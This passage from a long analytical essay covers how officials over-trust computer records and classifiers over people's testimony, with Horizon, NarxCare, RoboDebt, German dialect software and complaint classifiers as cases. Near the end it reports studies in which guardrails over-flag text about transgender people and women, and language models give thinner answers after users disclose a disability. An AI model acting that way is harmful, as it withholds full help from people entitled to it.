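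### Detecting AI text

Some offices may want to run complaints through a detector, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. The law firm Shakespeare Martineau warns that these tools remain unreliable and may be unfair, particularly to multilingual, disabled and neurodivergent people. This warning is the firm's judgement and does not establish how often current detectors misclassify people writing in a second language. An office would need that error rate for its own complainants, because a low average can hide a high rate in one group. If one in ten unaided writers used a second language, and a detector wrongly flagged 20% of those writers and 5% of fluent writers, its average error rate would still be only 6.5%.

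Even a perfectly accurate AI detector would not solve the problem. Shakespeare Martineau point out that most of these complaints are AI-assisted, with the person supplying the facts and the tool arranging them. If a tenant writes her account in Polish and has a chatbot translate it, the detector would flag her complaint because AI produced every English word. It would not flag a complaint from her neighbour if he invented a break-in and typed it out himself in good English.

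## Believing the machine's record over the person

A complaint can be clear, fluent and written without help, and still fail because a computer's record contradicts it. Suppose the housing office fits electronic locks. The tenant says the caretaker came in on the 4th, but the lock's log shows no opening that day. An official who treats the log as one of two accounts will ask how each could be wrong. If he treats it as fact, he will conclude that the tenant misremembered or made it up. He may have had no opinion of her before he saw the log. The log could be accurate and the tenant right if the lock records only key cards and the caretaker used an old metal key.

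Officials can make this mistake even with a very good system. Suppose a system makes a million entries and 99.9% of them are correct. People dispute 800 of the 1,000 wrong entries. They also dispute one in a thousand of the correct ones, because they forget or lie, which adds 999. Of the 1,799 disputed entries, 56% are correct and 44% are wrong. An official who relies on the overall accuracy will be 99.9% confident in each disputed entry. The record then has a credibility excess of about 44 percentage points, and the person has an equal credibility deficit.

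### What Horizon did

The British Post Office runs most of its branches through sub-postmasters, who are typically self-employed shopkeepers. From 1999 it connected their tills to Horizon, an accounting system supplied and maintained by the computer company Fujitsu. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have, and the sub-postmaster compared that figure with what was there. If there was less, the Post Office generally expected the sub-postmaster to pay the shortfall.

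Some shortfalls existed only in the software. In one fault that the High Court later examined, a clerk was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash to a small outreach branch. The screen did not respond, so the clerk pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, though the Post Office denied this for years.

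A sub-postmaster could pay a shortfall or accept it as a debt, but Horizon had no function for disputing one, so those who disagreed had to ring a helpline. Many put in their own money, which made the accounts balance, hid the fault, and could later look like an admission. Others signed accounts they believed were wrong so that they could open the next day, and prosecutors could then charge them with false accounting.

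Similar things had happened with Capture, a program that some branches used before Horizon. The Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Third Post Office ‘Capture’ conviction referred by CCRC* describes what happened to Narinder Aujla, a sub-postmaster in Dudley. He covered small losses himself until they grew too large. Helpline staff told him to roll them over to the next week, but the total rose each time he did. In 1996 auditors found a £10,000 loss, which he said he could not explain. A jury convicted him of theft in March 1998. He spent four months in prison and then repaid the £10,000 in instalments. The commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, sent his case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

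### "Nobody else has this problem"

Many sub-postmasters have said that helpline staff or investigators told them nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. If true, this would have been good evidence against them, since a fault in shared software should affect more than one branch. Being told this also led some of them to doubt their own competence.

Strong evidence of a software fault can look weak when each complaint is investigated separately. Suppose an investigator starts by thinking there is a 1% chance that the software produces false shortfalls, and that an honest-sounding report of an unexplained loss is three times as likely if it does. One report raises the probability to 3%, so the investigator reasonably suspects the sub-postmaster instead. Ten investigators who each handle one such report will all reach 3%, but someone who saw all ten reports would multiply the odds by three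 for each report and reach 99.8%.

This calculation assumes that the reports are independent, which an office may doubt if it suspects that complainants share a bias. But sub-postmasters who each thought they were the only one with a problem are unlikely to have copied one another. Their isolation made their agreement stronger evidence, though only for the Post Office and Fujitsu, which received the reports.

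In 2009 the trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters, and others began to recognise their own cases in them. The Post Office could now attribute the similarity between complaints to imitation. After a jury convicted the sub-postmaster Seema Misra of theft in 2010, a Post Office lawyer wrote that he hoped her case would discourage other defendants from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon". Misra was pregnant when she went to prison (Parallel Parliament, *Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026).

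### The convictions

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) writes that courts reportedly convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* puts the number at over 700. The Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions and other authorities brought the rest, which probably explains most of the difference.

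Mayer Brown count only 90 convictions in the preceding 11 years, most of them after Horizon first came into use in 1996. That is about eight a year, compared with more than 50 a year afterwards. The rise alone could not show whether sub-postmasters had become much more dishonest, Horizon was exposing thefts that earlier accounts had missed, or it was recording losses that had not occurred. Investigators could have looked for the missing money, but in many cases the only evidence of a loss was Horizon's figures.

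A group of 555 claimants, led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, took the Post Office to the High Court. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls, and that its original version was not remotely robust. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

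Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, led the public inquiry and published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. The Post Office Project, a group of legal researchers, quotes him as saying he was satisfied that a number of senior and less senior employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", according to Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025). These findings go beyond excessive trust in a machine, because an employee who knew about the errors and kept quiet helped courts and sub-postmasters to overestimate Horizon while knowing it was fallible.

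The BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims* reports that the inquiry found that at least 59 people contemplated suicide, ten of whom attempted it, and that more than 13 may have killed themselves. In the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, chair Nigel Railton admits that the company "did not listen to postmasters".

### The presumption that computers work

English law made it harder for sub-postmasters to be believed. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred a computer's statement as evidence unless the party relying on it could show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made it inaccurate. That party also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the statement.

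The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. Lord Arbuthnot, a longstanding supporter of the sub-postmasters, has told the House of Lords that the Post Office asked for the repeal. Since 2000, criminal courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly. The presumption is rebuttable. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was not, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains.

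Showing that a computer "may have been faulty" is hard for a defendant, because it usually takes error logs, and the organisation that runs the computer has them. In Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, the barrister Paul Marshall points out that Horizon defendants had to explain the system's problems to a jury when they could only describe their shortfalls. A prosecutor could treat those shortfalls, which were the defendants' best evidence that the computer was wrong, as evidence of theft.

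Restoring section 69 would not necessarily solve the problem, because it was still in force when the jury convicted Aujla. Since 1993, courts had let a witness without computer expertise vouch for a machine. In the leading case, a store detective who knew how the shop's tills worked was enough. Such a witness can say that the tills seemed normal, but tills with a hidden fault would seem normal too. An expert hired to look could find the fault. In 1997 consultants working for another sub-postmaster, Patricia Owen, identified several faults in Capture that users would not necessarily notice, but a court convicted her of theft anyway.

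The failure in the Horizon case was largely one of disclosure, since the Post Office withheld information that would have rebutted the presumption that its system was reliable. But the presumption and the lack of disclosure are connected, because a court that presumes a system reliable has less reason to order its owner to hand over the logs. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), from the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London, criticises judges for often refusing such orders when computer evidence is in dispute, and calls for more resources so that the defence can test claims of reliability.

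### Reform since 2025

Between January and April 2025, the government asked for evidence about the presumption. The ministry proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the results of automated fraud detection. The reform would not cover text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. The distinction is sensible, since a court does not need to test a phone's software every time someone produces a message. But a phone photograph may now include details that software has added, so some evidence will be hard to classify.

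The UK government warned when it launched the call for evidence that cases could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every computer worked correctly. But Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the Lords, asked, according to Parallel Parliament, how the law could leave computer evidence beyond challenge if it is so pervasive.

In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti proposed on 10 March 2026 to abolish the presumption that computer evidence is reliable. Courts would still admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, but would have to be satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable. Admitting undisputed evidence without further proof would have answered much of the worry about delay, because most computer evidence is not in dispute. Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister, Baroness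 Levitt, saying that France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and that German systems must meet formal test protocols. He added that criminal justice in such countries had not ground to a halt.

After meeting the minister, Lord Arbuthnot thought she was determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, rather than through legislation. He noted that this would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment, trusting the minister to continue the work. In September 2026 the ministry was still promising on its web page to summarise the responses it had received by April 2025. The presumption appears to remain in force in late 2026.

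The Capture cases are unfinished too. In the March debate, Lord Beamish said the Post Office was opposing the first of them in the Court of Appeal, according to Parallel Parliament. The sub-postmaster in that case had died, and her elderly husband was still waiting for the result.

### Opioid risk scores

Horizon's figures were supposed to describe money, but other systems score the person, and officials may use that score to decide whether to believe her. Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, examines software that American doctors use to estimate a patient's risk of misusing opioids, painkillers such as morphine. Her main example is Kathryn, whom a hospital discharged in July 2020 while her condition was still precarious. Kathryn's doctor told her she probably did not know how high some of the risk scores in her chart were. Pharmacies also turned her away.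 She knew she had never misused drugs, but saying so did not help.

The scores come from NarxCare, a commercial product that works with states' prescription records. According to Pozzi, such systems may use attributes such as the number of doctors a patient has consulted, traumatic experiences and criminal history. The company has not revealed exactly what goes into a score or how much each item counts. A patient with several illnesses may see many doctors for good reasons, but she cannot tell whether this raised her score. If it did, looking for another doctor after a refusal could raise her score further.

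Pozzi argues that doctors come to use the score as a marker of trustworthiness, a sign by which people decide whether to rely on a speaker. Fricker's example is being a gentleman in seventeenth-century England. People took a gentleman's word and doubted everyone else, although rank was no evidence of honesty. A risk score estimates the chance of drug misuse and doesn't measure whether a patient is really in pain. Someone at high risk of addiction can also have a severe injury. The score still looks like a better marker than rank because it seems neutral and comes from data.

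Markers matter most when there is little other evidence. If a patient with a broken arm says it hurts, an X-ray can support her claim. Chronic pain often leaves no such trace, so a patient's own report may be the doctor's main evidence. Her denial of drug misuse carries little weight, since nearly any patient would deny it. The doctor can therefore defer to the score without concluding that she is a liar.

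The law adds to the pressure that the software puts on doctors. Pozzi cites a count of thirteen states that required health workers to consult the prescription records. Doctors whom the authorities consider overprescribers risk legal action, while those who wrongly refuse a prescription have less to fear. Pozzi concludes that the injustice is structural, because it can occur without any individual choosing to exclude patients' testimony. A second opinion may correct one doctor's prejudice, but it is less independent when every doctor sees the same score.

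Pozzi accepts that doctors may disregard testimony for good reasons, so the disagreement is about whether the score is a good reason. Pozzi says it is not legitimate to apply a statistical pattern to an individual without considering her situation. That seems right if the doctor ignores everything else, but medicine depends on applying evidence about populations to individuals. A doctor could reasonably ask more questions because of a score with a known, low error rate.

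The empirical case is also incomplete. In interviews Pozzi cites, clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying prescription profiles, except for acute conditions they could verify. This shows that records can outweigh testimony, but the records were prescription histories, not computed scores. Kathryn's case shows the harm a wrong score can do, but not how many scores are wrong. The formula is secret, which makes the error rate hard for outsiders to establish and strengthens Pozzi's complaint that patients cannot contest the result.

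### Two welfare systems

Welfare authorities have reversed the burden of proof on a larger scale. *Epistemic Injustice and Government Information Systems* (Hulstijn, Dong and Markovich, 2024) analyses the RoboDebt scandal in Australia and the childcare benefits scandal (Toeslagenaffaire) in the Netherlands.

From 2015 to 2019, RoboDebt compared the income that benefit claimants had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where the two did not match, it often divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed that people had earned the same amount every fortnight. Suppose a man earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. His tax record correctly shows $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight, so he appears to have hidden $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when he earned nothing. People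 in his position had to find old payslips or bank statements, sometimes from years before, to clear themselves. The government later accepted that debts based only on averaging were unlawful.

The error in this example came from the calculation that connected the tax record to the man's reports, both of which were correct. An official who checked only whether the tax data was accurate would have confirmed the false debt.

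In the Dutch case, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits. A family could lose the whole year's allowance over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. When some parents asked for their files, officials sent them pages that were mostly blacked out, so they could not see what they were supposed to answer. Software helped choose whom to investigate, but strict laws and officials' suspicion also caused much of the harm.

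Hulstijn and colleagues find several types of epistemic injustice in the two scandals, including testimonial injustice, hermeneutical injustice and an unfair distribution of knowledge. They use "epistemic injustice" for unfair decisions that arise from differences in what groups know. This definition is wider than Fricker's testimonial injustice, which requires prejudice. It fits RoboDebt well because the man in the example did not know about the averaging, which would produce the same false debt for anyone with his income, whatever the officials thought of them.

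### When a record deserves to be believed

Records are usually more accurate than memory, and an office would make more mistakes if it ignored them. A lock's log made at the time may well be better evidence than a tenant's recollection a month later. But this general advantage does not show how often the record is right when someone disputes it. In the earlier example of a million entries, the answer depends heavily on how many correct entries people dispute:

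| Correct entries that people dispute | Disputes in which the person is right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% |
| 1 in 100 | 7% |

The system is 99.9% accurate in every row. An office in the last row is right to start by believing the record, as long as it still checks, but an office in the first row should start by believing the person. An office could find out which row it is in by investigating a random sample of disputes, using evidence from outside the system. The Post Office could not have learned this by counting convictions, because courts had relied on Horizon when they convicted people.

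The error rate also has to come from the same kind of use as the disputed record. A till may add up correctly almost every time but fail when its connection drops, and this wouldn't be apparent from a rate averaged over all transactions. Similarly, testing whether a lock records key cards doesn't show whether it records metal keys. Even if the record of a shortfall were correct, it would show only that money was missing. The sub-postmaster might have miscounted, or an assistant might have taken it.

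Someone with access to the logs can look for an error in their particular case. For a Horizon branch, the useful records would have included each keystroke and transaction, known faults, software changes and any remote access by Fujitsu. A patient disputing a risk score would need to see which facts about her were used and how each affected the result. Most people would also need an independent expert to interpret such records. An office that refuses access or has deleted the logs should not ask the complainant to identify the fault, since it has removed her means of doing so.

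Not every machine needs the same investigation. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, recommends three levels of scrutiny, depending on how complex, transparent and well supervised a system is. Under a similar American proposal, federal courts would apply the reliability test for expert witnesses to machine output that a party offers without an expert, but would exempt simple scientific instruments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025). The committee held the proposal back for further study in May 2026 (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

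A breathalyser can qualify for an exemption of this kind because technicians can test it against a sample with a known alcohol content. Nobody can test an old branch account this way, because the cash that was in the till that evening is gone. The office has to look for other evidence, such as a bank deposit, a delivery receipt or the same loss at another branch. If it finds none, it may have to leave the dispute unresolved, and an unexplained difference between a record and what a person says does not prove that the person is at fault.

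## Complaints that fit no category

Horizon gave sub-postmasters no way to dispute a shortfall, but everyone involved knew what a shortfall was. Someone who reports a new kind of wrong has a further difficulty, because neither the complaint form nor the program that sorts messages (the classifier) has a category for it.

### Three hundred cold flats

In an invented example, a city housing office fits controllers that lower the heating in a flat to 14 degrees when nobody seems to be home, which they judge by whether a sensor has detected movement in the past hour. Tenants who are ill or very old therefore have their heating turned down when they lie still for that long. Nobody has told them how the controllers work, and there is no word for what is happening to them.

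Each tenant reports what she has noticed. One writes that her flat is cold every afternoon, another that his electricity bill has doubled since he bought a fan heater, and a third that her father's cough is worse and there is mould by his bed. The office's classifier gives each message a score *s* for each of ten categories and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(category *k*) = e^(*s*ₖ) ÷ (e^(*s*₁) + … + e^(*s*₁₀))

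The ten probabilities always add up to 100%, so some category must get at least 10% even if the message belongs in none of them. If the office uses the most probable category, the first tenant's complaint goes to heating repairs. When an engineer visits and walks around the flat, the sensor detects him, the heating comes on, and he records no fault. If the office scores tenants by how many of their complaints it upholds, his visit also lowers her score.

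The office could instead require a probability of at least 50% before assigning a category, and mark everything else "unclear". But a message that fits no category and a message that makes no sense may both get about 10% in every category. An official who sees the label will probably assume that the tenant wrote badly, when the list may just lack the right category. Other programs split a long message into parts, so the heating, the bill and the cough go to three teams, and none of them sees the whole message.

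Suppose 300 tenants complain in one month and the classifier spreads their complaints evenly across ten categories. Each category normally receives 400 complaints a month, and the office opens an inquiry when one reaches 500. Each now has 430, so the office doesn't open an inquiry, although 100 of these complaints in a single category would have been enough. In general, if an inquiry takes *T* extra complaints and the largest share that goes to any one category is *s*, the office needs *T* ÷ *s* complaints before it acts, which here is 100 ÷ 0.1, or 1,000. Even if 30% of the complaints had gone to heating repairs, that category would have reached only 490.

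The total has risen from 4,000 to 4,300. If complaints arrive independently, random variation in a total of this size is typically about 63, the square root of 4,000. Someone watching the total would therefore see that something had changed, but might attribute the change to the weather.

The missing category is bad luck if nobody could have foreseen the problem. It is a hermeneutical injustice in Fricker's sense if ill and elderly tenants had no part in testing the controllers or drawing up the categories, and their absence is why nobody thought of a person lying still.

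### Why the tenants do not find one another

The tenants could work out the cause by comparing their experiences, which is how sexual harassment got its name. Milano and Prunkl, in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, recall that Carmita Wood, who had been harassed, understood what had happened to her only after talking to Lin Farley at Cornell University. Farley and her seminar students had been discussing their own experiences of unwanted advances, which led them to coin the term.

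Milano and Prunkl argue that algorithmic profiling makes such discoveries harder. Profiling infers things about people from data, often to decide what they see. People in a seminar room hear the same talk and can see who else is there, but someone watching recommended videos at home does not know what the software recommends to anyone else. Milano and Prunkl call this isolation epistemic fragmentation. In one of their examples, users who set their gender to female on Google's advertising settings page saw fewer advertisements for well-paid jobs than users who set it to male. Researchers discovered the difference by comparing profiles, but a woman who saw only low-paid jobs could not tell whether men were seeing the same ones.

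Isolation can keep people from forming a concept, especially when software groups them by a pattern that has no everyday name, so that they do not know they are a group. It can also keep a concept that some people have from reaching those who set the rules. A person may also know the concept without realising that it applies to her. For example, a rejected job applicant who understands discrimination may accept that she was rejected for lacking a qualification, although figures for all the applicants would show that the employer's policy disadvantages women.

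Milano and Prunkl's argument suggests, though they do not discuss complaints offices, that an office will receive fewer complaints about a shared wrong because many people will not realise they have anything to complain about. The complaints it does receive will also be less clear. A tenant might be only twice as likely to write "My flat is cold" if the controllers are flawed as if they are not, since ordinary faults make flats cold too. She might be 30 times as likely to write "The heating goes off when I lie down and comes back when I get up." If the office initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the controllers are flawed, the first message raises that to about 10% and the second to about 61%. A tenant is much more likely to write the second message if she has talked to someone with the same problem.

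The argument rests on examples rather than measurements of how isolated people are, and one example fits poorly. Milano and Prunkl mention girls who know that photographs on Instagram are posed and filtered, and who often discuss this at school, but still feel worse after looking at them. These girls already have the concept and can talk to one another, so isolation cannot be the main explanation. Milano and Prunkl also accept that the internet has made it easier than ever for members of marginalised groups to find their peers. Much depends on whether the people affected have some other connection. Tenants in one building might work out what is happening to them in an evening, while customers of the same bank may never meet.

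### When complainants have the word and the office ignores it

Suppose two of the tenants meet at a clinic, work out the pattern and call it a "stillness cut-off". Their tenants' association explains the term to the office, but the office keeps its ten categories. The tenants now understand what is happening to them, and only the office lacks the concept.

The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus uses the term willful hermeneutical ignorance for cases where people in a dominant position refuse to take up a concept that marginalised people have developed. Kristie Dotson calls the resulting wrong contributory injustice. They keep using inadequate concepts when better ones are available, which prevents others from contributing what they know. Milano and Prunkl see something similar on social media, where platforms moderate posts using rigid categories that users cannot help to create or change. A community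 that has recognised a new coded insult, for example, cannot add it to the platform's categories.

The two situations call for different remedies. While nobody has the concept, the office has to investigate, and it may reasonably fail for a while. Once the association has explained the cut-off, the office only has to add a category or look into the claim. The date of the association's letter matters because the office could not have refused to learn the term before anyone explained it.

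An office may still have good reasons to turn down a new category. It needs stable categories to compare years, and the term a group proposes may assume the point in dispute. If tenants want a heading called "theft of heating", the office could use "heating off while tenant at home" instead. This would bring the 300 complaints together without deciding who was at fault.

### Dialect recognition in German asylum cases

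An asylum seeker from Khartoum knows what kind of Arabic she speaks, but the software German officials use to identify it has no category for Sudanese Arabic. The Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has used this software, DIAS, since 2017. It is meant for applicants over 14 who have no identity papers or whose papers look suspect. Applicants describe a picture over the telephone in their mother tongue for two or three minutes, and the software compares the sounds and sentence structure with statistical models of each dialect. It then reports a probability for each one. Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) gives the example of 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi.

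The other categories are Egyptian Arabic, Iraqi Arabic, Dari and Persian. Anything else appears in the report as "other language" or "other dialect", according to *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, the German government's answer to questions from members of parliament in November 2023.

In an earlier answer, *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (August 2022), the German government maintained that the software has no error rate because its result is only a pointer for the interview. But the government does publish recognition rates, which for Arabic dialects were about 80% until 2020, 85% in 2022 and 87% in 2023. In 2022 the rate was 73% for Dari and Persian and 78% for Pashto, which the office stopped testing for in April 2023.

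These rates allow an estimate of how often an unfavourable report is wrong. In the first half of 2023, 19% of reports did not support what the applicant had said. Suppose the software misidentified 13% of truthful applicants, contradicted the applicant each time it did so, and caught every false claim. Then about 93% of applicants were telling the truth, and truthful applicants received about 64% of the unfavourable reports. This estimate is rough because the 13% comes from the office's own tests and covers only Arabic, staff recorded the 19% by hand, and some misidentifications may not contradict the applicant. But it suggests that an official should not treat an unfavourable report as a sign that the applicant is probably lying.

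A missing category may lead to more unfavourable reports for some nationalities. For Sudanese applicants, 36% of reports were unfavourable in 2020, 46% in 2021 and 71% in the first half of 2022, compared with 21% to 24% for all applicants. Yemeni Arabic is not on the list either, and 72% of reports on Yemenis were unfavourable in the first half of 2022. But only 9% were unfavourable in 2021, so the missing category cannot be the whole explanation. The 2022 percentages could also be based on as few as 17 Sudanese and 18 Yemenis, and some of the unfavourable reports may have been correct.

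People whose speech falls between categories, such as those who grew up near a border or have lived in several countries, also fit the list poorly. Verfassungsblog points out that officials use the software when they do not know where someone is from, so they cannot easily exclude such people beforehand. The linguist Mark Liberman directs the American centre that supplied most of the training data. In AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software*, he calls it "pretty much hopeless" to draw clear lines between spoken Persian, Dari and Pashto. Liberman is not a specialist in these languages, and his case is stronger for Persian and Dari, which are varieties of one language, than for Pashto.

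The government says that the report proves nothing by itself and that applicants can respond to it in the interview. However, Manzotti observes in *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers’ country of origin* that officials have the report before the interview and prepare their questions from it, so the applicant's account comes second. She adds that nationality is a legal status, which a dialect cannot establish even when the software identifies the dialect correctly. A German university evaluated the system in 2024 but had not published its results by June 2026.

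Maitra (2025), in *Voice AI and Hermeneutical Injustice at the Border*, argues that the software also distorts the concept of a legitimate asylum seeker. He draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a performance in which people play established roles for an audience. Border officials used to judge for themselves whether an applicant fitted the role of asylum seeker, but Maitra thinks that software now largely defines what the role sounds like. He says it distorts the role in three ways: it favours the Arabic dialects in American datasets, it treats the timbre of a voice as a reliable sign of origin, and it is less accurate for rarer dialects, whose speakers are then more likely to seem fraudulent. Applicants whose voices do not match the role may fail to convince officials, or may stop believing that they deserve asylum.

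The government's figures give this argument only limited support. They combine all Arabic dialects in one recognition rate, so they do not show whether rarer dialects do worse. The office had 6,680 training recordings of Levantine Arabic and 1,823 of Maghrebi, yet in the first half of 2022 reports failed to support the claims of 29% of Syrians and 3% of Moroccans. People may falsely claim to be Syrian more often than Moroccan, but the comparison shows that a small training set does not necessarily lead to more unfavourable reports.

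Maitra plans to interview applicants but has not yet done so, so his claim about how they see themselves is untested. A woman from Khartoum still knows where she comes from when the software contradicts her, and her immediate problem is a credibility deficit. The argument is more convincing about officials. If they learn from thousands of reports what a genuine Syrian is supposed to sound like, they may apply that idea even to people the software has never tested, who have no say in it.

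### What filters remove

Language models could in principle understand a complaint without a list of categories, if they have learned enough about the experience it describes. However, developers use pretraining filters to remove unwanted text before a model learns from it, and guardrails to check the messages going into and out of a finished model. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters and three guardrails on English sentences from the web that mentioned people's gender or region of origin.

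The comparison between groups used only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so the rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary text. Llama-Guard, a guardrail from Meta, flagged 38% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 22% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. It flagged 30% of the sentences about women and 19% of those about men. The other two guardrails showed the same pattern, as did a filter that removes any text containing a word from a list of sexual terms. A filter based on a list of slurs flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than sentences about people who are not transgender.

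The gap was largest for Central Americans. Llama-Guard flagged 96% of sentences that mentioned them and 26% of those that mentioned people from other regions. But 99% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans also contained a word from the list of sexual terms, so the gap may have more to do with the kind of web page the sentences came from than with nationality.

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The researchers had chosen many sentences that the systems disagreed on, so these percentages may overstate how often the systems are wrong.

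The study shows that some groups lose more text to filtering than others, but not that models therefore misinterpret their complaints. That would follow only if the filters removed people's accounts of what happened to them, the model learned less about such experiences as a result, and the loss was large enough to affect how it interprets a complaint. The first two conditions have some support. The students wanted to keep 16 sentences because they were first-person testimony, and Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier research in which filtering out terms for a group made models work less well for that group. But a model trained on a large part of the web may still have been trained on many such accounts from elsewhere.

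A guardrail placed in front of an office's model could affect complaints more directly, by blocking them before they reach the model. A woman who reports sexual harassment may have to quote what the man said, and two of the three guardrails agreed moderately well with the list of sexual terms. However, the study did not test complaints, and a guardrail may treat a report of harassment differently from an advertisement for sex.

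### Reading without categories

Current language models can easily restate a message such as "the heating goes off when I lie down", and would probably suggest the motion sensor as the cause. An office could also use a model to group the month's complaints by likely cause, without giving it any categories. Even if the model identified the common cause in only a third of the 300 complaints, it would produce a group of 100, enough for an inquiry in the invented example. Some groups would be coincidental, so staff would have to check them.

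Free text does not always contain enough information to identify the problem. The tenant who wrote about mould and her father's cough never mentioned the heating, so no reader could infer from her message alone that the sensor was involved. To connect her complaint with the others, the office would also need to know which flats have the new controllers.

The lack of a suitable category can also cause problems at a later stage. Even if a model interprets each message correctly, it may spread the 300 complaints as widely as the classifier did if it then has to choose one of the ten old headings so that the office can assign a team. A summary can have the same effect, because models may turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, just as they tend to turn dialect into standard English. For example, "goes cold when I lie down" may reach the official as "intermittent heating fault".

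Software can also treat an unfamiliar account as suspicious. *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (Bundesministerium des Innern, June 2026), a draft bill from the German interior ministry, describes AI that would alert caseworkers to contradictory, incomplete or unusual statements in immigration and asylum cases. Staff would still make every decision. A contradiction is some reason to doubt a statement, but the first person to report a new form of persecution will almost inevitably say something unusual. An alert could help her if it leads the caseworker to ask more questions, but a caseworker who associates these alerts with false claims will start the interview doubting her.

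## Which groups bear the discount

How much a group suffers from wrongly dismissed complaints depends on how often its members have cause to complain, how often the office dismisses their well-founded complaints, and how seriously each dismissal harms them.

Suppose an office handles complaints from two groups of 10,000 people. In the first group, 200 people have a well-founded complaint and the office dismisses 10% of them, wrongly turning away 20 people. In the second, 800 people have one and the office dismisses 15%, wrongly turning away 120. The second group's burden is six times as large, although its false dismissal rate is only one and a half times as high.

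burden = people with a well-founded complaint × false dismissal rate × cost of a dismissal

If the office lowered the second group's rate to 10%, it would still wrongly dismiss 80 of that group's members, four times as many as in the first group. If instead the second group had cause to complain only as often as the first, the office would wrongly dismiss 30. An office that compares only dismissal rates will find a gap of five percentage points and may think it small.

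Costs can widen the difference further. Suppose a dismissal costs people in the first group £50 on average, because they mostly complain about bank charges, and people in the second £300, because they mostly complain about missing benefit payments. The totals are then £1,000 and £36,000.

Most of the available studies measure proxies for the false dismissal rate, such as how a chatbot answers a question or what a doctor writes in a file. Some are much more informative about complaints than others.

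### Disability

In *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked five language models 500 academic questions, many at graduate level, each once on its own and again after various mentions of a disability, such as "I am deaf and rely on captions." One question was how to derive a well-known equation for pricing stock options. It got a full derivation when asked on its own, but a user who had first asked for help with a screen reader got a comparison with insurance and an offer to go into more detail, with no equations.

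Answers lost an average of 0.34 in technical content, on a scale from 0 to 1, after someone disclosed a disability. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scale counts losses and ignores gains. Two answers to the same question always differ a little, so the average would be above zero even if the disability made no difference. Two other results are more convincing because they could have gone in either direction. Human raters preferred the answer given without the disclosure in 82% of comparisons, and answers given after a disclosure had a reading level almost one school grade lower.

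The study is weak evidence about complaints because it didn't include any. The loss was also smallest in medicine (0.21) and about average in law (0.33). But an office that answers complaints with a similar model might send a disabled person an explanation too vague to challenge. Upadhyay and colleagues say disabled users must then ask again, accept the simpler answer or hide their disability, and they call this extra effort an "inclusion tax". A complainant often can't hide a disability. A tenant who reports a broken lift without saying that she uses a wheelchair leaves out the reason it is urgent.

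### Accents

Older telephone systems removed the caller's accent by turning speech into text before passing it to a language model. Newer speech models process the sound itself. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) used voice cloning to ask three of these models the same questions in six English accents, with a male and a female voice for each. Another AI model rated the 2,880 answers for helpfulness.

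Across all the answers, the differences between accents were small enough that they could be due to chance. When the rating model compared answers in pairs, answers to Eastern European speakers lost 192 times and won 142. Women with this accent did worst, getting a poor answer 42% of the time, compared with 25% for women with a southern British accent. Eighteen human raters saw clearer differences than the rating model, and ranked answers to Eastern European and Chinese speakers significantly below answers to Americans. The models were about equally polite to everyone, so a caller would have had no obvious sign that her advice was vaguer than other people's.

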